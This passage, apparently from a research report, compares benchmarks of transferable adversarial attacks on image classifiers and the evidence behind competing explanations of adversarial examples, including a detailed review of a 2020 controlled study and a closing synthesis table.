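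The targeted attacks did much worse than the untargeted ones, even though they ran for 300 steps instead of 10. The ranking also changed, with L2T far behind OPS in the untargeted tests but far ahead in the targeted ones, except against most of the defences, where L2T almost never succeeded. Wang and colleagues conclude that methods designed for targeted attacks generally do better at them, and single out Everywhere Attack. But in their own figures L2T, which was designed for untargeted attacks, beats Everywhere Attack by 56.6% to 41.3%.

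### Different targets, different winners

Researchers long tested transfer mainly between convolutional networks. Yu and colleagues tried 12 attacks on 18 target models of four types: convolutional networks, vision transformers, spiking networks, whose units send discrete pulses, and dynamic networks, which process selected patches of an image until their prediction has high confidence. The table gives fooling rates for five of the attacks with ResNet-50 as the source. "Shifting" optimises the perturbation over shifted copies of the image, and "linear backpropagation" skips the network's nonlinear units when it computes the gradient.

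| Target | Shifting | Skip gradient method | Linear backpropagation | Interaction penalty | Momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 31.2% | 85.4% | 91.5% | 66.3% | 62.0% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 3.6% | 13.4% | 9.5% | 7.8% | 6.2% |
| SNN-VGG16 (spiking) | 33.1% | 73.8% | 84.3% | 60.3% | 68.6% |
| DyNN-R50/96 (dynamic) | 23.7% | 19.2% | 17.5% | 12.6% | 18.0% |

Shifting is the worst of the five methods on VGG-16 and the best on the dynamic network. The interaction penalty works better than momentum on the convolutional network and the transformer, but worse on the spiking and dynamic networks. Some of the errors that the spiking and dynamic networks make may also occur on the clean images, because Yu and colleagues only checked that the seven source models classified those images correctly.

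Yu and colleagues propose three stricter tests: whether an example fools the average prediction of all 18 models, how many of the models it fools, and whether it fools every one. These tests can rank attacks differently. With ResNet-50 as the source, the skip gradient method fooled the average prediction more often than linear backpropagation did (21.6% against 13.4%), but it fooled slightly fewer individual models (7.7 against 8.3). At most 5.6% of examples fooled all 18 models, a rate reached by DI with a vision transformer as the source. They conclude that earlier work overestimated transfer.

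Defences change the ranking of attacks again. Zhao and colleagues tested NRP, a network trained to remove perturbations, and DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model. CDA succeeded on 3.9% of images against NRP and 62.0% against DiffPure, while DI succeeded on 81.4% and 16.1%, respectively. The researchers attribute this to each defence working best on perturbations like those used in its design. NRP learned to remove smooth, large-scale patterns like CDA's, while DiffPure's added noise is better at masking fine detail.

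### Two benchmarks and their rules

When attackers transform the image, they can average the gradient over several random copies at each step. More copies improve transfer but take more computation. Zhao and colleagues found that papers often compared a new method using many copies with an older one using a single copy. From Inception-v3 to ResNet-50, a method called VT reached 68.6% with 20 copies, while DI reached 65.4% with one copy and 76.5% with 20. At equal settings, DI, which dates from 2019, beat all four later methods of its kind that Zhao and colleagues tested.

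In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, DI scores 49.6% and Admix, one of those later methods, scores 56.6%. The number of copies probably explains much of the difference, because a variant of DI that uses several resized copies scores 68.1% in the same benchmark.

Wang and colleagues also found that newer attacks are not always better. A 2021 attack that reduces the variance of the gradient averaged 52.7%, while two later gradient methods averaged 36.3% and 39.9%. The best gradient method, which searches for flat regions of the loss, reached 77.5%.

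Both groups recommend comparing an attack with others of the same type. Zhao and colleagues also recommend giving similar attacks the same settings, measuring the visibility of the perturbations in several ways, and plotting transfer against the number of steps. In their tests, momentum attacks peaked within ten steps and could then get worse, while most other attacks needed about 50 to level off. Zhang and colleagues had found that more steps also helped the momentum attack until it levelled off. Comparing attacks at a single number of steps can therefore favour one method without anyone noticing.

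Wang and colleagues recommend reporting how much computation is used and using the newer, more robust versions of standard pretrained networks. They also advise saving adversarial examples as ordinary image files before testing them. Some studies test images with pixel values that these files cannot store, and rounding the values may remove part of the perturbation.

Random variation seems to be a smaller problem. When Zhao and colleagues repeated their experiments five times with 1,000 images, the standard deviation never exceeded 1.3 percentage points. None of the papers that introduced the 23 attacks included a statistical analysis.

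### Predicting a single example

An attacker can use a fooling rate of 80% to predict the overall result of many attempts, but not whether the next one will work. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) argued that this limit matters to an attacker who cannot risk failing, such as someone trying to get past an airport's face recognition system.

Researchers trained a source network on MNIST and made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 digit images. They then tried every example on 100 target networks that differed from the source only in their random starting weights. On average, an example fooled 8% of the targets, and only 2% gave the same wrong label as the source. Examples made from the same image fooled similar shares of the targets, but that share varied widely between images. On CIFAR-10, the average example fooled 36% of the targets.

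Katzir and Elovici next made matching sets of CIFAR-10 examples on two source networks that again differed only in their starting weights. The two sets gave the same result on a target 80% of the time, but agreement fell to 27% when they left out the examples that fooled no target. Finally, they tried the MNIST examples on 100 random forests and fooled 74% of the forests on average. An example's success against the neural networks had a correlation of only 0.24 with its success against the forests.

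Katzir and Elovici conclude that predicting whether a particular example will fool an unknown target is practically impossible. The random forest results are good evidence for this when the attacker does not know what kind of model the target is, but the evidence is weaker when the attacker does. On CIFAR-10, the examples' individual success rates had a standard deviation of 0.45, and the largest possible value for an average of 36% is 0.48, so most examples must have fooled either nearly all the targets or hardly any. An attacker could train a few networks of the same design to find out in advance which examples work. The 27% agreement does not rule this out, because the matching examples were different images made on different networks.

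The attack they used also stops very close to the source model's decision boundary, and such examples are the least likely to transfer. Transfer might be more predictable for examples that use the whole perturbation budget. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) addresses their concern about the consequences of failed attempts and measures transfer separately for attackers with different levels of knowledge about the target.

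### What a higher fooling rate can support

Many explanations of transfer rest on the same kind of argument. A researcher proposes that some property makes examples transfer, designs an attack that increases this property, and reports a higher fooling rate. But the gain may come from larger perturbations, more computation at each step or a favourable choice of targets.

How well the interaction penalty works can depend heavily on the setting. It did worse than momentum on the spiking and dynamic networks, and when Wang and colleagues added it to the momentum attack, success on VGG-16 rose only from 57.9% to 59.4%. They used 10 steps where the original experiments used 100, so this does not refute the hypothesis about interactions. But a general explanation of transfer should hold across different sets of targets and numbers of steps.

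A real gain in transfer can have a different cause from the one proposed. For example, an attack can transfer better from a source model whose outputs are less similar to the target's. Zhao and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with five modified versions, using DenseNet-121 as the target. The version that transferred best raised the success rate from 79.6% to 99.5%, yet it classified only 34.9% of clean images correctly and its outputs were the least similar to the target's. If greater similarity explains the gain, it must be similarity of another kind, perhaps in the gradients.

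Measuring the proposed cause directly gives stronger evidence than the fooling rate alone. To explain why DI did so well, Zhao and colleagues measured how much each method's transformations lowered the network's score for its top label, which they took as a sign of how varied the transformed images were. DI had the highest value, 0.23, and also transferred best. Admix had the lowest, −0.035, and transferred worst. However, Admix's negative value only means that its transformations raised the score. If the five methods were ranked by the size of the change, Admix would come second, and the ranking would no longer match how well they transferred.

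## How the reviews judge the explanations

Researchers can compare attacks by their fooling rates, but they have no such measure for explanations. Reviewers judge each hypothesis in a sentence or two and rarely state the standard they apply.

Most of the reviews agree that no hypothesis has gained general acceptance. Akhtar and colleagues write that many hypotheses "fail to generalise, and the remaining often conflict with each other". Xu and colleagues also report no consensus in their 2025 survey, but call the hypotheses they list illuminating even though some are still controversial. Zhang and colleagues write in their survey of vision attacks that the cause "remains an open question".

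Serban and colleagues find too little evidence to reject the linearity explanation completely, but they accept that Tanay and Griffin showed that adversarial examples are "not only" due to linear behaviour. This is consistent with much of the original claim, because Goodfellow and colleagues had called linearity the "primary cause", not the only one.

*Recent Advances in Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) is more optimistic, saying it is "getting clear" why networks are sensitive to imperceptible perturbations. Serban and colleagues published their survey the same year, as did Machado and colleagues, who found no universally accepted explanation. The three groups could draw on much the same literature, so they probably differ in how much evidence they require.

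### The standards behind the verdicts

Serban and colleagues mostly ask for experimental evidence. They note that no study had tested whether the geometry of the data manifold limits the chance of finding adversarial examples. They also want more evidence that Gilmer and colleagues' link between test errors and adversarial examples holds for high-capacity models. They contradict themselves on curvature. They report that a boundary with little curvature makes a classifier more robust, but in the next sentence they write, probably by mistake, that limiting the curvature can increase sensitivity.

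The reviews also consider it unsettled whether adversarial examples occupy small or large regions. A later theoretical paper, *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023), proves that the regions can be exponentially small, in which case another small change to the image may restore the correct label. This does not contradict the experiments that found large regions, because the theorem does not show how common small regions are in trained networks.

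Akhtar and colleagues put more weight on counterexamples. They say the linearity hypothesis does not generalise, because Tanay and Griffin found classes that a linear classifier can separate without being vulnerable. But they also cite Krotov and Hopfield's work on dense associative memory, a type of network that stores patterns, as new evidence that linearity plays a role. Even with the counterexample, linear behaviour could still produce most of the adversarial examples found in image classifiers.

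The 2023 paper on seemingly stable classifiers draws a more careful conclusion from a counterexample. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that networks are unstable because their Jacobians are large. The Jacobian is the table of rates at which each output changes with each input, so large entries mean that a small change to the image can change the output a lot. The paper proves that adversarial examples can also arise in systems without large Jacobians. It concludes that there is a second way for them to arise, and that the first remains possible.

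Reviewers also consider whether hypotheses fit together. Akhtar and colleagues treat conflicts between them as a weakness, whereas Serban and colleagues try to combine linearity with boundary tilting. They suggest that small changes to many pixels add up and together move the image across a tilted boundary. Two hypotheses conflict only if they predict different results, and here linearity may describe how far the changes move the image, and boundary tilting how far it must move to cross the boundary.

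Reviews also often judge an explanation by whether defences based on it work, although a defence can fail even when the explanation behind it is correct. Serban and colleagues doubt the vanishing-gradients hypothesis partly because constraining gradients "is not an efficient defense", and they doubt that adversarial examples lie off the manifold partly because detectors built on this idea work poorly.

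Thermometer encoding, for example, is a defence that replaces each pixel value with a list of zeros and ones. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.7 could become seven ones followed by three zeros. The network can then use different weights for different levels of brightness, so the score no longer has to depend linearly on the pixel value. Machado and colleagues cite the defence in support of the linearity hypothesis, as a useful method that came from it, but their table of defences records that Athalye and colleagues bypassed it. By Serban and colleagues' standard, this failure would count against the linearity hypothesis. But the failure shows only that this encoding did not protect the network, and a less linear network might still be safer.

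Usefulness for making attacks is even weaker evidence for a hypothesis, because a useful hypothesis can still be wrong or incomplete. Machado and colleagues answer criticism of the linearity hypothesis by pointing out that the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool were based on it. But these attacks require a network to be nearly linear only close to an image, and an attacker can exploit this regardless of what put the decision boundary there. *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) applies a similar standard to non-robust features. It summarises the objections by Nakkiran and by Li and colleagues, but still calls the concept a "crucial foundation" for research on robustness.

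Machado and colleagues set the highest standard, which is proof. They write that no explanation is universally accepted "due to the lack of proofs", and hope that a proved one would direct defenders to the actual flaw. But researchers have proved several results, for concentric spheres, for Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task and for untrained networks. Researchers lack evidence that networks trained on photographs meet the conditions of these proofs, and another theorem about an artificial task would not supply it.

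### Stars for attacks and defences

Serban and colleagues do have an explicit scoring system, but they use it for 28 attacks and 45 defences, not for the hypotheses. Each method gets from one to three stars in four categories:

- **Strength.** An attack scores higher if it needs smaller perturbations, fools models more often, can aim for a chosen label, works on many images or beats many defences. A defence gets one star if someone has broken it.
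- **Complexity.** An attack that takes a single step gets one star, and one that takes many steps gets two or three. A defence gets three stars if it requires changing the model completely.
- **Experimental setup.** Tests on MNIST earn one star, on CIFAR-100 two and on ImageNet three. The score for an attack also depends on the models used, and the score for a defence on how clearly its designers stated what an attacker can do.
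- **Research impact.** This is the number of citations per month on Google Scholar.

The table gives the scores for three attacks and three defences.

| Method | Strength | Complexity | Experimental setup | Research impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method (attack) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Universal perturbations (attack) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
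| Thermometer encoding (defence) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| MagNet (detector) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

These scores do not apply to the hypotheses behind the methods. The fast gradient sign method, which was designed to be quick and to illustrate the linearity hypothesis, gets one star for strength because it takes only a single step. All 12 detectors in the catalogue also get one star for strength. This is consistent with Serban and colleagues' doubts about the off-manifold hypothesis, but it does not test the hypothesis.

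Experimental setup would be the easiest of the four categories to adapt to explanations. A hypothesis tested only on handwritten digits would then score lower than one tested on ImageNet. Research impact would be the least useful, since people who reject an explanation can still cite it. Serban and colleagues warn that citation counts do not directly measure quality.

Machado and colleagues do not rate explanations on a common scale either. Their large comparison table covers defences, listing each one's approach, the attacks it supposedly resists and any work that has bypassed it. Han and colleagues sort explanations into three perspectives without grading them.

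### A controlled comparison from 2020

*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* comes closest to comparing the explanations directly. The researchers stated six hypotheses, labelled A to F, and tried to change one suspected cause at a time. They measured each network's accuracy under attack and its confidence in its answers. They called a network "misleading" if it was wrong and confident, and "unreliable" if it was wrong but unsure. They attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method because a stronger attack might have defeated every network and hidden the differences between them.

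**Linearity (A).** They trained networks with two hidden layers of 200 units on MNIST, varying the penalty on large weights. A stronger penalty makes the weights smaller, which they took to make the network less linear. The accuracy curves crossed repeatedly as the perturbation budget grew, so no penalty was clearly best, but the confidence curves stayed well apart. They concluded that linearity is related to high confidence in wrong answers, but could not conclude that it causes the errors.

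However, the penalty is a poor way to make a network less linear. Halving every weight and the constant of a linear classifier leaves it exactly as linear as before. All its scores halve, which lowers its confidence, but its labels and the perturbation needed to change them stay the same. With two classes and the usual conversion to probabilities, a score of 4 means 98% confidence and a score of 2 means 88%. Smaller scores alone would therefore produce roughly the same result as the experiment.

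**Probabilities that add up to one (B).** Most classifiers use a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities that sum to 1. A network without a "don't know" option must then give high confidence to whichever class it has not ruled out. If the scores for three classes are −5, −6 and −2, the softmax gives the third class a probability of 94%. A sigmoid, which converts each score separately, gives it 12%.

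The researchers trained one network with each formula and its usual loss function. As they had predicted, confidence under attack was lower with the sigmoid. At attack budgets below about 0.1, accuracy fell faster with the softmax, but above 0.1 it fell further with the sigmoid. They attribute the faster early drop to the way the softmax links the class probabilities. A weak attack that lowers the correct class's probability must raise another's, which speeds up the first errors. Under a strong attack, they argue, the sigmoid does worse because the wrong class's probability can rise without any other having to fall.

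**Both causes together (C).** Since neither change clearly improved accuracy, the researchers next removed both suspected causes at once. They replaced the final linear layer with one of two alternatives that compare the image's internal features with stored patterns. In the simpler version, similarity to a pattern depends on the distance between them:

similarity = exp(−distance / 4σ²)

Here σ is a fixed width, while the second version learns a separate width for each feature. In both versions, the class probabilities don't have to add up to one.

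As the attack grew stronger, the accuracy of networks with either replacement levelled off clearly above that of ordinary networks, and their confidence kept falling. The version with learned widths was slightly more accurate but much more confident. The researchers concluded that the two causes have a stronger effect together than separately.

The new layers also change more than these two causes. They lower the network's confidence on any input far from its stored patterns, as in the RBF network that Goodfellow and colleagues tested. Because the similarity formula is almost flat at large distances, an attack can have very little gradient to follow. Networks trained with BANG had seemed robust for a related reason until researchers tried another attack, and the experiment with the new layers used only the fast gradient sign method.

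**Bridges between images (D).** Earlier work suggested that a network tends to join all the images of a class into one connected region. If a few images lie far from the rest, the network may have to build narrow "bridges" to them across parts of input space where it has little data, and adversarial examples may lie on these bridges. To test this, the researchers trained ten small networks on CIFAR-10 and picked out the training images that all ten got wrong. They then trained a deeper network on the full training set, another without those images, and a third without an equal number of randomly chosen images.

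The network trained without the difficult images was the most accurate under attack and only slightly less accurate on clean images. The random removal shows that the size of the training set doesn't explain this result. But the researchers acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, because they could not locate any bridges. Some of the difficult images may also have had wrong labels, and Nakkiran's artificial task shows that fitting wrong labels can make a network vulnerable without any bridges.

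**Number of classes (E).** The researchers trained nine classifiers, the first on the digits 0 and 1 and each later one on one more digit, up to all ten. Robustness fell as the number of digits increased, even when they kept the training set at 10,000 images. They used MNIST because a network can recognise all ten digits about as accurately as two, so lower accuracy on clean images would not explain the fall. However, they always added the digits in the same order, so some of the fall could come from which digits they added, since 0 and 1 look much less alike than 4 and 9.

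**Spacing of the classes (F).** The last experiment used a ResNet-50 and three sets of images, each with 11 classes and 1,000 training images per class. The researchers compared the distance between classes with the distance between images of the same class:

- In the style set, each class is one photo-editing style. The same photograph appears in every class with different colours and contrast, so images from different classes are often closer together than images from the same class.
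- In the content set, the classes are ordinary ImageNet categories, with a ratio somewhere in between.
- In the band set, every image is random noise within a narrow range of brightness, such as 0 to 23 for one class and 24 to 47 for the next. Two images from the same band typically differ by about 10 brightness steps per pixel, and two from neighbouring bands by about 26.

The network was most robust on the bands and least robust on the styles, as the hypothesis predicts. When the researchers made the bands overlap, robustness fell. Much of the result for the bands is simple arithmetic, because a classifier that uses average brightness changes its answer only after an attacker shifts every pixel by about 12 steps, half the distance between the centres of two bands. The styles are a more realistic test, but the three sets also differ in which patterns a network has to learn, so spacing may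 not be the only reason for the ranking.

The researchers conclude that geometric causes tend to be more direct, while statistical ones, such as the softmax, mainly make wrong answers more confident. The first two experiments support the claim about confidence. The ranking of causes is less certain, because the six experiments used different networks and datasets and never measured two causes on the same scale. An effect may also look weak because the researchers barely changed the cause, as with the penalty on weights.

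The paper reviews pockets, boundary tilting and non-robust features as popular explanations but tests none of them directly. It does not test transfer either.

### Changing a cause in both directions

Researchers often claim that a defence works because it removes a particular cause. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* argues that future studies should also make the supposed cause worse and check that robustness falls, since the defence might have worked for another reason. The experiment on class spacing meets this standard because the bands increase the spacing relative to ordinary photographs and the styles reduce it.

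Gorton and Lewis changed first superposition and then robustness in their toy models, but in ResNet18 they could change only robustness.

Some experiments compare two explanations more directly. For example, Izmailov and colleagues removed low-variance features and uninformative features separately. Crawford and colleagues estimated how many attacks exploit bugs, but their estimates depended heavily on the perturbation budget, so a comparison made at one budget may not hold at another.

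### The families compared

The following table is this report's own synthesis of the evidence, not a ranking from any of the reviews. In an intervention, researchers changed the proposed cause and measured the effect on robustness or transfer. "Large models" means networks for full-size photographs, such as ImageNet classifiers, or larger systems. An explanation with a counterexample does not cover every case but may still cover many.

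| Family | Tested by intervention? | Accounts for transfer? | Tested on large models? | Known counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients and linearity | Yes, by changing image size and penalising large gradients | Partly: models may learn similar weights, but the hypothesis does not explain why transfer varies so much | Yes, through attacks on ImageNet classifiers | A linear classifier that resists attack when half of each image separates the classes clearly |
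| Geometry of boundaries and data | Partly, by changing the spacing of classes and removing low-variance features | Partly: nearby boundaries allow transfer, but their similarity also needs explaining | Yes, but mostly by measurement without intervention | Adversarial examples on the data manifold, against the off-manifold version only |
| Non-robust features and data | Yes, by training on altered images and wrong labels | Yes: models trained on similar data learn the same fragile patterns | Partly, on a nine-class version of ImageNet | Nakkiran's examples, which fool one network but carry almost no useful features |
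| Superposition | Yes in toy models; in vision transformers, less overlap barely improved robustness | Yes in an artificial task, but not shown for real images | Partly, on ResNet18 by changing robustness, not superposition | Logistic regression on two digits, which is vulnerable without overlapping features |
| Interactions between perturbed regions | Yes, by penalising interactions during an attack | Partly: lower interactions often improve transfer, but may not be the cause | Yes, on ImageNet classifiers | Linear classifiers, which have adversarial examples but no interactions in their scores |
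| Accounts specific to transfer | Partly, by altering digits so that two models use different features, and by searching for flat regions of the loss | Yes, but they do not explain why the source model is vulnerable | Yes, on ImageNet classifiers and vision-language models | Random forests, which transferred examples can fool although they have no useful gradient to align |
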